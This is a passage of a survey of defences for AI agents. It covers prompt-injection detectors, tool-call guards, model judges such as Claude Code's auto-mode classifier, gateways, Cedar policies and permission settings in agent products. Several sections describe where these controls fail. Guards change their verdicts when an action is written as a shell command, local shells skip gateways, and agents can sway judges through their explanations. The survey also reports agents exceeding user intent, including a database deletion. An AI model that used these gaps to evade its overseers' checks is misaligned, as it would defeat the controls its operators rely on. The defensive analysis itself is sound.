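The false alarms were often on plainly harmless text. PIGuard gave its highest score, 1.00, to a message confirming that a password had changed. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a 2025 comparison by Mozilla.ai, recommended PIGuard because of its results on a benchmark called BIPIA. Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's published training data. PIGuard caught 95% of the attacks in Liu's BIPIA test. None of those attacks were among the 1,116 inputs, but the emails and tables surrounding them were of the same kind. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on documents and tool results containing planted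 instructions, did best on both agent benchmarks without having been trained on either.

Even that success may not extend to other kinds of documents. Heimann and colleagues tested Horizon-Labs on contracts, where it flagged 12% to 15% of clean documents. Its scores also rose when they inserted harmless text, so it was partly detecting that someone had edited the contract. An operator whose agents read contracts would learn little from the AgentDojo figures and should measure false alarms on its own documents. All of these tests use fixed attacks, and detection rates would be lower against attackers who adapt to a particular filter.

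### Filters made for tool calls

While the detectors above look for suspicious text, other classifiers judge whether the agent should take a particular action. TS-Guard, trained by Mou and colleagues, receives the user's request, the steps so far and the proposed call. It decides in turn whether the request is harmful, whether the call is connected to an injected instruction, and whether the call is safe. TS-Guard caught 89% of the unsafe actions in AgentDojo, compared with 22% for Llama Guard 3 on the same calls. It can also return its reasons to the agent so that the task can continue. With that feedback, agents made 65% fewer harmful calls on average and completed about 10% more of their legitimate tasks under attack.

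A guard of this kind can learn a false rule from its training data, such as that any use of a payment tool is dangerous. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by generating groups of matching examples. In each group, one agent takes an unsafe action at a certain step. Two others have exactly the same history up to that step, but one declines the action and the other finds a safe alternative. A fourth uses the same tools for a harmless task. Training gives more weight to whichever kind of action, safe or unsafe, the guard currently judges less accurately. In the paper's tests, StepGuard reduced attack success by 77% and task completion by 2.8 percentage points.

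Most such tests present each action in JSON, a format with named fields. Coding agents usually act through one or two general tools that run whatever code or command they receive. A hotel booking might therefore reach the guard as JSON, a line of Python or a shell command (a line of text for the operating system). In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested whether the form of an action changes the guard's verdict. They used a program to rewrite 1,938 actions from AgentDojo and AgentHarm in each form without changing the request, the history or the action's effect. A second program converted each result back to confirm that nothing had changed. They also made trivial edits, such as adding a space, to measure how often a guard changes its verdict for no reason.

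| Guard | Harmless AgentDojo actions blocked, as JSON | Change when written as a shell command |
|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +47 points |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +30 points |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +27 points |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +21 points |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (general model) | 8% | +2.5 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (general model) | 1% | 0 |

Four of the five specialised guards blocked far more harmless actions when these were written as shell commands. TS-Guard newly blocked 196 of 868. If a company's agents made 100,000 harmless calls a day, all as shell commands, an increase of 21 percentage points would mean 21,000 more wrongful blocks a day. The Python form had a smaller effect. Three of the guards (Safiron, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent) normally judge whole plans or histories, so their poor starting figures are weak evidence of how well they do their usual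 job. Of the two guards that judge single steps, TS-Guard and StepGuard, only TS-Guard was affected. StepGuard's matched training examples might explain this, but five guards are too few to tell.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the effect with a forty-line parser that turns the command back into the original record before the guard receives it. This works because their commands are simple and reversible. A real coding agent may write a long script with no equivalent tool call, and the parser would not help there.

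### A second model as judge

General-purpose models did well in that test without special training, which is one reason to use them as judges. In a typical design, from *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), the judge receives the user's request, up to 20 earlier steps, the full arguments of the proposed tool call, the tool's definition and notes on its effects. The judge returns "allow" or "block", and the system blocks the call if the check itself fails.

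It is hard to decide what information the judge should receive. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge that checks many of the actions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the judge to make a bad decision, and withholds tool results because they may contain injected instructions. A separate filter scans the results and adds a warning to the agent's context when one looks like an attack. Demirkiran and Ernstberger's tests partly support withholding explanations. When they removed the agent's explanation, Claude Sonnet 5 blocked fewer harmless actions in AgentDojo, where the explanation often repeats the injected instruction, but AgentDoG blocked many more harmless actions.

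Anthropic's judge works in two stages to save time and money. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at length, but only about calls the first has flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and both stages together 0.4%. However, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. In the earlier example of 100,000 calls, the two-stage rates would give about 400 false alarms and eight correct ones. That is much better than 2,000 and nine, but still 50 false alarms for each correct one.

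Adding a second stage does not necessarily increase the number of misses. Heimann and colleagues had a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screen contracts for planted instructions and a stronger one, Opus 4.8, review whatever Haiku flagged. On their own contracts, the second stage removed all the false alarms without adding any misses, and the whole process cost less than a sixth as much as using Opus throughout. Spotting an instruction to an AI reviewer in a contract is probably easier than deciding what a user meant to authorise.

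When no model judge checks an agent's commands, a tired person often has to. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each received one dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's judge blocked 89% of them. Anthropic was studying its own product, and the testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they might have been more careful with their own files. Even so, the setting alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

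### Combining code with a judge

A language model is a poor tool for checking some parts of a policy, such as whether a customer booked within the last 24 hours. *Think Before You Act* (2026) uses code for those parts. Before the agent runs, a language model reads the written policy and, for each tool that changes data, writes a Python function that checks facts in the records, a list of yes-or-no questions about the conversation, and a logical rule that combines the answers. For a flight cancellation, the function calculates how long ago the customer booked, and one of the questions is whether the customer asked to cancel.

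When the agent proposes such a call, the function runs first, and then a second model, Kev, answers the questions. Kev costs about $0.0017 per task, against $0.0231 for GPT-4.1 as the judge, because it returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. An answer counts as "no" only if Kev gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less. If the function finds a violation or the rule fails, the agent gets the reasons and can revise the call. After two revisions, the next proposal goes ahead without a check. This limit is reasonable for catching honest mistakes, but an operator who wanted to enforce the email rule would have to change it.

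In a single trial on 50 airline tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 50% without the checks and 72% with them. It reached 68% with the Python functions alone and 57% with Kev's questions alone, so ordinary code accounted for most of the improvement. Sending every call back once, whether or not anything was wrong, didn't improve GPT-4.1's results, but it helped another agent model, gpt-oss-120b, as much as the full system did.

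The largest gains were on telephone-support tasks. All eight agent models improved, and the share of tasks they solved in all three attempts rose by an average of 17 percentage points, but the improvement disappeared when a different model played the customer. The main failure in these tasks is giving up too early, and a separate check looks for troubleshooting steps the agent has skipped. The results are therefore better evidence that checks can make an agent more reliable than that they can stop forbidden actions.

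A separate test of Kev's judgement used 260 labelled airline calls, of which 101 were wrong. At the 5% threshold, Kev flagged 32 of the wrong calls and 2 of the 159 correct ones. Even a perfect judge would have passed another 42 of the wrong calls, because the questions covered the airline's policy and the errors lay in what the customer had asked for. Thresholds also did not carry over between models. On shorter inputs, a smaller version of Kev caught 8 of 69 wrong calls at 5% and 16 at 10%, with no false alarms at either setting.

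### Why one text is not enough

A filter that receives one text at a time cannot apply the office assistant's email rule, however accurate it is. Depending on where it runs, it receives one of these:

| Place of the filter | Text it receives |
|---|---|
| User's request | An instruction to summarise an account and send the summary to the customer's accountant |
| Tool result | A confidential file with no injected instructions |
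| Tool arguments | An outside address and an ordinary business summary |
| Final answer | A short message saying the summary is on its way |

None of these breaks the rule on its own. A filter could block every email that takes customer data outside the company, but it would also block emails the operator permits, such as one based on a non-confidential file. *LEANGUARD* (2026) points out that permission may also depend on the state of the company's records or on a previous authorisation, and the call may not include either.

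A judge with the agent's history does better because it receives both the file read and the email. It still needs information on whether the file was confidential, which addresses belong to the company, and what the operator's rule is. Without the rule, it would probably approve the email because the employee asked for it. A judge like Anthropic's, which receives no tool results, would also need to get the file's label from another source. Anthropic reports that its judge's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% after it gave the judge more information about the environment, including whether a code repository was public or private.

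A judge that receives only the last 20 steps won't see the file read if it happened earlier, but longer inputs are harder to judge. Among airline calls with more than about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) of context, the smaller version of Kev caught 2 of 32 wrong calls and the full version caught 11. For a rule this definite, software that records the file read and checks for it later would be more dependable than a model that has to spot it in the context.

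Filters and judges can check any internal action that the operator sends them, but they can relate an action to earlier ones only if they also receive those earlier steps. Operators can reuse a filter on other systems, but they need to retest its threshold and error rates on each system's data. One team can oversee the filters if they run as a shared service, for example at a gateway, and the team can confirm that every agent uses it.

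## Gateways between agents, models and tools

A company with many agents can put a filter or rule in a gateway that the agents' traffic passes through, instead of building it into each agent. A model gateway carries requests to language models. A tool gateway carries tool calls, usually over MCP. An outbound web proxy carries any other traffic an agent's machine sends to the web. Vendors often sell model and tool gateways together as an "AI gateway".

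Gateways can monitor much of what happens inside an agent, because most agents use a model that runs on someone else's servers, and any tool result that affects the model's next choice has to be sent there. The common objection that gateways miss what happens inside an agent does hold for work the agent does on its own machine.

### A request through a model gateway

Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, describe the model gateway at PayPal, the payments company. PayPal built it on Envoy, an open-source proxy. By September 2026 more than 12,000 developers and hundreds of business applications used it to reach over 100 models from several suppliers. A request goes through four steps:

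1. The caller presents an internal PayPal credential, and the gateway works out which person or registered application it belongs to.
2. The gateway reads the model's name from the request body and checks whether this caller may use that model. It then obtains the supplier's credential, which the caller never receives, and checks spending and rate limits.
3. It translates the request into the supplier's format and forwards it. The reply streams back in small pieces, and the gateway translates each piece as it arrives.
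4. It writes a record of the caller, the model, the token counts, the cost, the status and the duration. Blocked requests leave a record too.

The record doesn't include the text of the prompt or the reply. An investigator could learn from it that the office assistant called a model at 10:14, but not that the model proposed an email.

PayPal writes its access and spending rules in Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent decision engine. The gateway collects the facts, such as the caller's managers and the money already spent this month, and the Rego policy only returns a decision. Administrators can therefore test a draft rule on current usage before it blocks anyone. Access rules name senior managers instead of teams, so a team that moves to another department gets that department's rules without anyone editing the rules.

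The gateway refuses requests if the service that makes these decisions is down, but traffic continues if the service that collects metrics is down. An earlier version of the gateway kept its usage records in an in-memory queue and silently lost some, for example when the queue was full or a client disconnected early. PayPal now writes the records through Envoy's access log, which also covers interrupted requests.

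For applications that handle sensitive data, the gateway also checks prompts for that data, using pattern matching and a detection model that PayPal hosts itself. It can block the request, mask the data, or replace each value with a made-up one in the same format and restore the original in the reply. Sasidharan and colleagues say that this reduces exposure but can't guarantee that no sensitive data gets out.

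The gateway handles millions of requests and about 200 billion tokens a day. In a benchmark at about 2,260 requests a second on two small servers, it added a median delay of 4 milliseconds, and 11 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. Real delays are probably longer, because the benchmark used a simulated model and a cached identity check, and left out the work done on replies. They would still be short compared with the seconds a model often takes to answer. The concentration of risk may be a bigger drawback than the delay, since the gateway can obtain credentials for every supplier, which makes it a valuable target.

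### What passes through the model's context

Sasidharan and colleagues note that coding agents resend their standing instructions, tool definitions and conversation history on every turn. This gives a model gateway a good record of the agent's actions. In the office assistant's case, one request contains the confidential file, and the reply contains the proposed email. The gateway therefore has the information it needs to apply the operator's email rule without storing earlier requests, and it could remove the email from the reply before the harness sends it.

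PayPal's gateway extracts the names of the tools the model calls and uses them to suggest which unused tools a developer could remove. A separate PayPal platform controls access to tools.

Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, built AgentWarden, a proxy that can block tool calls in the model's replies. Fixed rules reject all calls to some tools, including the one that runs shell commands, and check the arguments of others for dangerous patterns. A small language model judges most of the remaining calls. The proxy replaces each rejected call in the reply with a short notice.

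AgentWarden checked 447 tool calls in a run of 500 tasks and blocked 26.2% of them, including all 70 shell commands, which a rule bans outright. The language model also wrongly blocked about 22 harmless file writes. On the injection attacks in AgentDojo, AgentWarden reduced attack success only from 90.3% to 88.9%. Sidik and Rokach explain that these attacks arrive in tool results, while AgentWarden governs tool calls. But the attacker's emails and bank transfers were also tool calls. AgentWarden was in a position to block them and had the information, but it had no rule for distinguishing bad transfers from good ones.

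A model gateway receives the tool calls a model proposes, but the harness may change a call's arguments or refuse to run it. The outcome reaches the gateway only through what the harness puts in the next request. Some model services store the conversation themselves, so the client sends only new messages and the gateway would have to keep its own record of earlier ones. A harness that shortens a long conversation may also drop the record of an earlier file read.

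Tool-call formats also differ between models. Sidik and Rokach had to write a parser for the model Hermes 3 because it puts tool calls in the text of its reply instead of in a separate field. They also had to map tool names, because the shell tool is named `exec` in the agent program OpenClaw and `execute` in the framework DeepAgents.

### A call through a tool gateway

AgentCore Gateway, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, carries calls from agents to remote tools. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* gives an example call, a web request with an identity token in its header and the method, tool name and arguments in its body. For the office assistant's email, the arguments would be the recipient, the subject and the text. The gateway checks the token and arguments against its policies. If they allow the call, the gateway forwards it to the tool and returns the result;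 otherwise, it returns an error message. The gateway can also write logs and traces to Amazon's monitoring services.

The call doesn't show what the agent did earlier, but the gateway also receives each tool's result. It would therefore receive the confidential file if the assistant's file tool were behind the same gateway.

Amazon made these policies generally available in March 2026. They are stored outside the agent, so a security team can change them without touching the agent's code, as AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) explains. Teams write them in Cedar, an open-source policy language. A rule that lets only the accounts department send email, and only inside the company, might look like this:

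```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"MailTarget___send_email",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway identifier>"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("department") &&
  principal.getTag("department") == "accounts" &&
  context.input.recipient like "*@example.com"
};
```

The first part of the policy names the kind of caller, the tool and the gateway, and the second adds conditions. The department comes from the identity token, which the model can't alter, but the recipient comes from the arguments, which the model wrote. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, the gateway refuses every call that no policy permits, and a `forbid` rule overrides a `permit` rule, whatever their order. The gateway also refuses every tool call if it lacks permission to evaluate policies.

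Cedar has no loops and stores nothing between requests, so its policies can be analysed mathematically. AWS's tools can find a policy that allows everything, a policy that can never apply, and two policies that conflict. They can also compare versions of a policy. In one of AWS's examples, a policy permits bulk discounts except on limited editions, and someone narrows the exception to orders of more than 200. The new version permits the discount on an order of 73 limited editions, which the old one refused, so the tool reports it as more permissive even though the extra condition looks stricter.

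The analysis can't check whether a policy matches its author's intent. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* starts with a requirement that refunds be "$500 or less" but gives a policy that permits only amounts below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. This kind of mistake is worth checking for because AWS also lets administrators describe a rule in English and have a language model write the Cedar version.

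When an agent asks which tools are available, the gateway leaves out those that the caller could never use. Models sometimes invent tool names, so AWS's argument that a model can't try to call a tool it doesn't know exists is too strong. The check on each call blocks forbidden tools, and the shorter list mainly reduces wasted attempts.

AgentCore's policies cover only MCP tools. MCP servers can also offer prompts and resources (data for an agent to read), and the gateway always allows requests for these. If a server offered the customer's file as a resource, the assistant could read it without a policy check.

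Dogwood, an extension of Cedar, can base a decision on earlier calls in the same session, which the assistant's full email rule would need. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* warns that Dogwood's session limits are not hard limits, because the caller supplies the session identifier.

Tool gateways can also run content checks. The gateway in *Governed MCP* checks a call's format, the agent's trust level, its request rate and known attack patterns, then has a language model judge the call, and finally applies the operator's own rules. The steps that use ordinary code take about 11 microseconds in total, including the audit record, while the language model takes about 358 milliseconds. Most of the faster checks run first, so the model only judges calls that pass them.

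### Microsoft's gateways

Microsoft sells similar controls in two products. The older one, API Management, is a general gateway for web services, and Microsoft describes its AI features as an extension of it, not a separate offering. Thornton (2026), in *From Azure Policy to APIM*, explains that its policies are XML documents, and mentions token limits, lists of allowed models and content-safety checks. A token limit might look like this:

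```
<inbound>
  <llm-token-limit
    counter-key="@(context.Subscription.Id)"
    tokens-per-minute="5000"
    estimate-prompt-tokens="true" />
</inbound>
```

This limits each subscription (a key that Microsoft's gateway issues to a client) to 5,000 tokens a minute. An XML policy is a list of processing steps that can also rewrite a request or send it elsewhere, whereas a Cedar policy only returns a decision. InfoQ's *Azure API Management Ships Unified Model API and MCP Content Safety* (2026) reports that Microsoft extended the content-safety step to MCP tool calls and messages between agents in June 2026. Policies on an MCP server currently apply to every tool the server offers, so the simplest way to give the mail tool its own rule is probably to publish it as a separate server.

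The newer product, Azure AI Gateway, became generally available in November 2026. Microsoft's *Introduction to Azure AI Gateway* (2026) describes it as a dedicated managed service for model and tool traffic. The service gives models aliases, so a team can change the model behind an alias without changing the agents that use it.

Setting up either product doesn't guarantee that agents use it. Connecting the gateway to Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, doesn't stop anyone from calling Foundry directly, according to Rios's *A closer look at Microsoft Foundry AI Gateway* (2026). Foundry's gateway feature for tools is in preview and covers only new MCP tools that are created in the Foundry portal and don't use its managed sign-in. A company can block direct calls with network restrictions, but private networking for Azure AI Gateway was still in preview at launch, according to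 InfoQ's *Azure AI Gateway Reaches General Availability as a Standalone Service* (2026).

Gateways can also cover agents that a company did not write. InfoQ (2026) reports that Databricks, a data platform company, governs coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex by routing them through its own model service. Much of that product was still in beta in August.

### Outbound web proxies

An outbound proxy handles web traffic in general and does not have to distinguish agents from other senders. It usually identifies the sender by machine, network address or proxy password, which may not show which user the agent is working for. The client requests a connection to a host, such as a mail provider's server. The proxy checks the host against its rules, opens or refuses the connection, and logs the host, the time and the amount of data transferred.

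Almost all web traffic is encrypted, so an ordinary proxy can see which site an agent connects to but not what it sends. It can stop the office assistant from contacting an unknown website, but an email to a colleague and an email to an outside accountant both look like a connection to the mail provider. Some proxies decrypt the traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again, which requires the agent's machine to trust the proxy's certificate. Such a proxy can read the whole request, but each mail provider uses its own format, so a rule about recipients would need a separate version for each one. The proxy would also have to be trusted with every password and file that passes through it.

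The table lists what each gateway can read. Whether it uses or stores a field depends on its configuration.

| Gateway | Fields it can read | The office assistant's email there |
|---|---|---|
| Model gateway | Caller's credential, model name, instructions, tool definitions, conversation, tool results, proposed calls | The file's text and the proposed email |
| Tool gateway | Caller's token, tool name, arguments, result | Recipient, subject and body |
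| Web proxy without decryption | Sender's address or password, host, port, time, volume | A connection to the mail provider |
| Web proxy with decryption | The same, plus the full web address, headers and body | The email in the provider's format |

A proxy is useful mainly as a backstop, because it also carries traffic from scripts that never make a tool call. This works only if the network blocks every other way out, as default-deny networking does.

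### Work that reaches no gateway

A network gateway can intercept MCP messages sent over HTTP to a remote server. Messages that pass directly between the harness and a server on the agent's own machine do not reach the gateway, and neither do calls to tools built into the harness, such as a coding agent's file editor.

A model gateway still receives the model's proposed calls to local tools. If a call would run a script, the gateway can inspect the command but not what the script does once it is running. In April 2026, while connecting AgentWarden to DeepAgents, Sidik and Rokach found a case where the gateway didn't receive the command either. The command ran through the framework's local shell and returned the contents of a real folder on the host machine, but no tool call had passed through the proxy. They recommend using DeepAgents without the local shell and with a sandbox.

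This is a single observation in one version of one framework, so it can't establish how common the problem is. But it shows that an agent may have acted even when the gateway's log is clean. Measuring which actions reach each control gives a fuller answer.

### How the list of tools affects the agent

A tool gateway combines the tools of many servers, and how it presents them affects the agent even when no policy blocks anything. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen et al., 2026) compared seven MCP gateways. Four (AgentCore, agentgateway, LiteLLM and Lunar MCPX) are "flattened", meaning they give the model one list of all available tools. The other three (Enkrypt, Strata and Bifrost) are "hierarchical", meaning they give the model a few special tools for finding the others.

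The main tests used 450 of the benchmark's 524 tasks, from customer management, finance and travel. A third were ordinary tasks, a third had a malicious instruction in the user's prompt, and a third had one in the tools or in the data they returned. To imitate a large company, the team added up to 1,500 irrelevant tools from a pool of 11,118 real ones. The table gives averages for agents that used GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's Agents SDK.

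| Measure | Flattened | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed, no added tools | 87.2% | 85.1% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, 1,500 added tools | 83.3% | 85.6% |
| Successful attacks through the prompt, no added tools | 44.2% | 44.7% |
| Successful attacks through tools or data, no added tools | 47.2% | 30.9% |
| Tokens per turn, no added tools | 8,300 | 9,100 |
| Tokens per turn, 1,500 added tools | 233,300 | 12,600 |
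| Time per task, no added tools | 20.8 s | 30.1 s |
| Time per task, 1,500 added tools | 64.1 s | 38.7 s |

A flattened gateway clearly costs more, because it puts every tool's description into every model call, so each added tool raises the bill. The differences in completed tasks are too small to rank the two designs, since two percentage points are three tasks out of 150 and the team ran each test once. Agents using two of the four flattened gateways, AgentCore and agentgateway, completed at least as many tasks with 1,500 added tools as with none.

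Hierarchical gateways also let fewer indirect attacks succeed. Almost all of that advantage came from attacks in the tools themselves, because a malicious tool can't influence a model that never looks it up. The two designs did about equally well against instructions hidden in returned data, because both pass the data on. With GPT-5.4, even the best gateway, Bifrost, let 21.3% of the indirect attacks succeed.

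Having to look up tools hindered agents running the weaker GPT-5.1. They completed 47.5% of ordinary tasks behind hierarchical gateways and 75.3% behind flattened ones. Behind Enkrypt they completed only 23.3%, partly because the model called tools that did not exist. Enkrypt's low attack rate in that test is weak evidence of security, because agents that failed at most ordinary tasks were also likely to fail at the attacker's task. Switching the harness from OpenAI's SDK to OpenClaw raised task completion with all seven gateways.

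Zheng, Chen and colleagues ran the gateways in their default configurations, so these figures measure how gateways present tools, not how well their access rules work. If an operator gave each agent access only to the tools it needs, a flattened gateway would also present a short list.

### Eight rules for every call

Ting Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, tested access rules directly. The paper defines eight conditions that should hold for each call, even when the model is following an attacker's instructions:

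- A tool's description can't grant permission.
- A person's approval can't replace a missing permission.
- The check applies to the resource that the tool will really open, whatever the caller calls it.
- A permission belongs to a particular caller, who may be someone's authorised delegate.
- A permission covers a particular tool and resource, and ends when it expires or someone revokes it.
- When an agent moves data through a dedicated transfer function, the destination must accept that kind of data.
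- Every refusal leaves a record that belongs to that request.
- An approval covers one request and works once.

Ting Liu enforced the eight conditions in two separate programs. One is a gateway that works with the tool service behind it, and the other is a central runtime called HCP. Liu tested both programs, and some weaker setups for comparison, on 18 scripted attacks and 25 legitimate workflows.

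| Control | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate workflows completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 18 | 25 of 25 |
| Ownership checks, text scanning and approval prompts, with every prompt approved | 11 of 18 | 24 of 25 |
| The same, with every prompt declined | 3 of 18 | 14 of 25 |
| Gateway with all eight conditions | 0 of 18 | 25 of 25 |
| HCP with all eight conditions | 0 of 18 | 25 of 25 |

The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the same author designed the attacks, the conditions and both controls. The agreement between the two programs is more useful, because it suggests that an operator can get this protection from a gateway and the services behind it without moving its agents to a new runtime. Ting Liu also removed the checks one at a time to find out which ones mattered. Six of the attacks succeeded without the check for a matching permission.

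A further test used live models on 24 AgentDojo tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol read the planted instructions in 141 of 144 sessions but never attempted the attacker's task, so the controls had no attacks to block. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed four attacks without the controls. With them, it made ten calls towards an attacker's goal, and the controls blocked all ten.

The controls also refused 40 calls unrelated to an attack, mostly because a date, title or channel name differed from the expected one. In 13 sessions the protected agent failed a task that the unprotected agent completed. The permissions in this test came from the benchmark's reference solutions, which list the exact changes each task requires. A real operator has no such list and would have to write broader permissions, which would probably wrongly refuse fewer calls but also block fewer attacks.

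Neither program could stop an agent from reading a confidential note it was allowed to read and then putting the text into an ordinary argument of a call to a permitted destination. Ting Liu tried two remedies. One limits where data may go for the rest of the session after a sensitive read. It stopped the leak, but it also blocked an unrelated meeting summary because the agent had read a calendar earlier. The other gives the agent a reference to the note instead of its text, and the agent can pass the reference only to destinations that accept such data. That works for moving a file but not for summarising one, because the office assistant has to read the customer's file to summarise it.

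A gateway receives the internal actions that pass through it, but not what the agent does on its own machine. A model gateway receives these actions as proposals and results, while a tool gateway receives them as complete calls. One rule can cover agents from different suppliers if they all send their traffic through the gateway and the rule allows for differences in tool names and formats. One team can manage the rules and records for every agent behind the gateway, but it needs another way to find agents that bypass the gateway.

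## Permission and policy settings in individual agent products

Most agent products have built-in settings that limit the agent. A permission mode determines how much the agent can do before it asks for approval. Rules make exceptions for particular tools or commands: an allow rule lets an action run without asking, an ask rule requires confirmation, and a deny rule blocks it. Switches turn off whole tools, such as web search, and scope settings limit the agent to certain folders or websites. Spending limits cap the agent's total usage and can also be set outside the product, as they are in PayPal's gateway. Administrators can lock some of these settings so that users can't change them.

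### Defaults and enforcement in three products

The table compares two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, with Amazon Bedrock, a platform companies use to build business agents. The coding agents' defaults come from Anthropic's *permission modes* and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The Bedrock column is based on AWS's documentation for AgentCore Gateway and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, a survey of agent products by Wang, Li and Tian (2026).

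| | Claude Code | Codex | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | A second model reviews most commands in the user's place | The agent works freely in the project folder, and asks before editing files elsewhere or using the network | Agents inherit the company's cloud permissions, and an administrator has to attach guardrails; the gateway's policies refuse any tool call that none of them permits |
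| Conflicting rules | Deny beats ask, and ask beats allow | Forbid beats prompt, and prompt beats allow | In the gateway, forbid beats permit |
| What enforces the settings | The Claude Code program, plus the operating system if the sandbox is on | The operating system for the sandbox, the Codex program for approvals | AWS's cloud platform |

Until August 2026, Claude Code started by default in Manual mode, which prompts the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Anthropic then made auto mode the default on most subscription plans, and later for interactive sessions on every plan. Auto mode's classifier is the judge described earlier. Scripts that run Claude Code without a person present still start in Manual mode. Because nobody can answer a prompt there, Claude Code blocks any call that needs approval unless a rule or another program approves it.

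Codex divides permissions between two settings. The sandbox mode determines whether commands can only read files, can also write in the project folder, or have full access. The approval policy determines when Codex must ask for approval. In a folder without version control, Codex recommends starting with read-only access because mistakes there are harder to undo.

Claude Code enforces its permission rules whether or not the model complies, unlike the instructions in a project's CLAUDE.md file. But Anthropic warns that a rule for a shell command matches the command's text, so it may miss the same program started another way, and that a rule against reading a file doesn't cover a script that opens the file. Anthropic recommends adding the operating system's sandbox where a restriction must hold.

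### When settings conflict

Suppose a coding agent proposes the command `git push origin main`, which uploads its changes to a shared code repository. Three people have written Claude Code rules that match it:

| Source | Rule |
|---|---|
| User | allow `Bash(git push origin main)` |
| Project | ask `Bash(git push *)` |
| Administrator | deny `Bash(git push *)` |

Claude Code checks the deny rules from every source first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules. It applies the first match, regardless of how specific the rule is. Suppose an administrator's rule denies a push, a project's rule requires Claude Code to ask first, and a user's more specific rule allows it. Claude Code refuses the push. If the administrator removed the deny rule, Claude Code would ask before pushing, even in auto mode. The user's rule would let the push go ahead without a prompt only if the project's rule were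 removed too.

The result would be the same if the three people swapped rules, because the strictest rule applies, whoever wrote it. A user can therefore block something that the administrator allows. Because administrators rank higher, no one else can remove or override their rules. Administrators can also make Claude Code ignore all permission rules except their own.

Codex would also refuse the push, because it too applies the most restrictive matching decision, according to OpenAI's *Rules*. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* states that an administrator's command rules can only prompt or forbid, so they can't loosen a user's own restrictions.

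Settings with a single value, such as the mode a session starts in, need a different method. Claude Code uses the mode given on the command line, if there is one, and otherwise the one from the highest-ranking settings file. The command line can therefore override an administrator's default mode, and ruling out a mode requires a separate setting that disables it. Project files can't start a session in auto mode or in the mode that skips permission prompts, which is sensible because they may come from a stranger. For the same reason, a project's allow rules take effect only after the user has agreed to trust the folder, though its ask and deny rules don't need that step.

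Codex separates administrators' requirements from their defaults. Users can change a default during a session, and Codex restores it at the next start. If a user chooses a value that a requirement forbids, Codex switches to a permitted value and notifies the user.

The restrictions in both products have exceptions. Codex can download requirements from OpenAI's servers and keep a copy. As of June 2026, if the download failed and Codex had no valid copy, it continued without those requirements. Requirements stored on the machine still apply, so they are a better place for the most important restrictions. In Claude Code, an extension called a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses, but by default it cannot do this on a machine with managed settings or in a session signed in to a Team or Enterprise account.

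### How 21 products differ

Wang, Li and Tian studied the public documentation of 21 agent products as of April 2026. Sixteen let people set the agent's scope, 15 ask for approval while the agent runs, and 14 accept written policies. The products enforce these settings at very different layers:

| Layer | Examples |
|---|---|
| The model's own compliance | Claude Code's CLAUDE.md, Cursor's rules files |
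| The agent program | Claude Code's blocked commands, Cursor's protected files |
| An agent framework | LangChain, CrewAI |
| The operating system | Codex, Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI |
| A container or virtual machine | Manus, Devin, OpenClaw |
| The cloud platform | Amazon Bedrock, Google's Agent Development Kit |

Many products combine two or three layers of control, and the easiest policies to write are usually the weakest. Ordinary users mostly write plain-language instructions, which work only if the model follows them. The stronger layers require configuration files or administrator rights.

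The survey also compares whether each product's restrictions can change during a session. Manus fixes its virtual machine's boundaries at the start. In Gemini CLI, Copilot CLI and Claude Code, users' approvals widen the agent's permissions, and nothing narrows them again automatically. Cursor's administrator policy and OpenClaw's configuration can become stricter or looser. The survey lists Codex's sandbox mode as fixed once chosen, but OpenAI's documentation says users can switch to read-only mode with a command.

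Default permissions range from open to closed. Aider, a coding agent, has no sandbox. Cursor edits files automatically but asks before running shell commands, and the survey counts Codex and Gemini CLI as closed by default. These labels are rough, since Codex can edit the project's files straight away. Wang, Li and Tian blame open defaults for every public incident they collected, but they name only one, in which Replit's agent deleted a production database in July 2025. That is too little evidence to rank the defaults by safety.

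One of the survey's main findings is already out of date. In April, it found no product that automatically checked actions against the user's intent, and took this as a sign that such checks weren't reliable enough. Claude Code's default classifier now blocks actions that go beyond what the user requested.

### How carefully people answer prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which isn't subject to fatigue, approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

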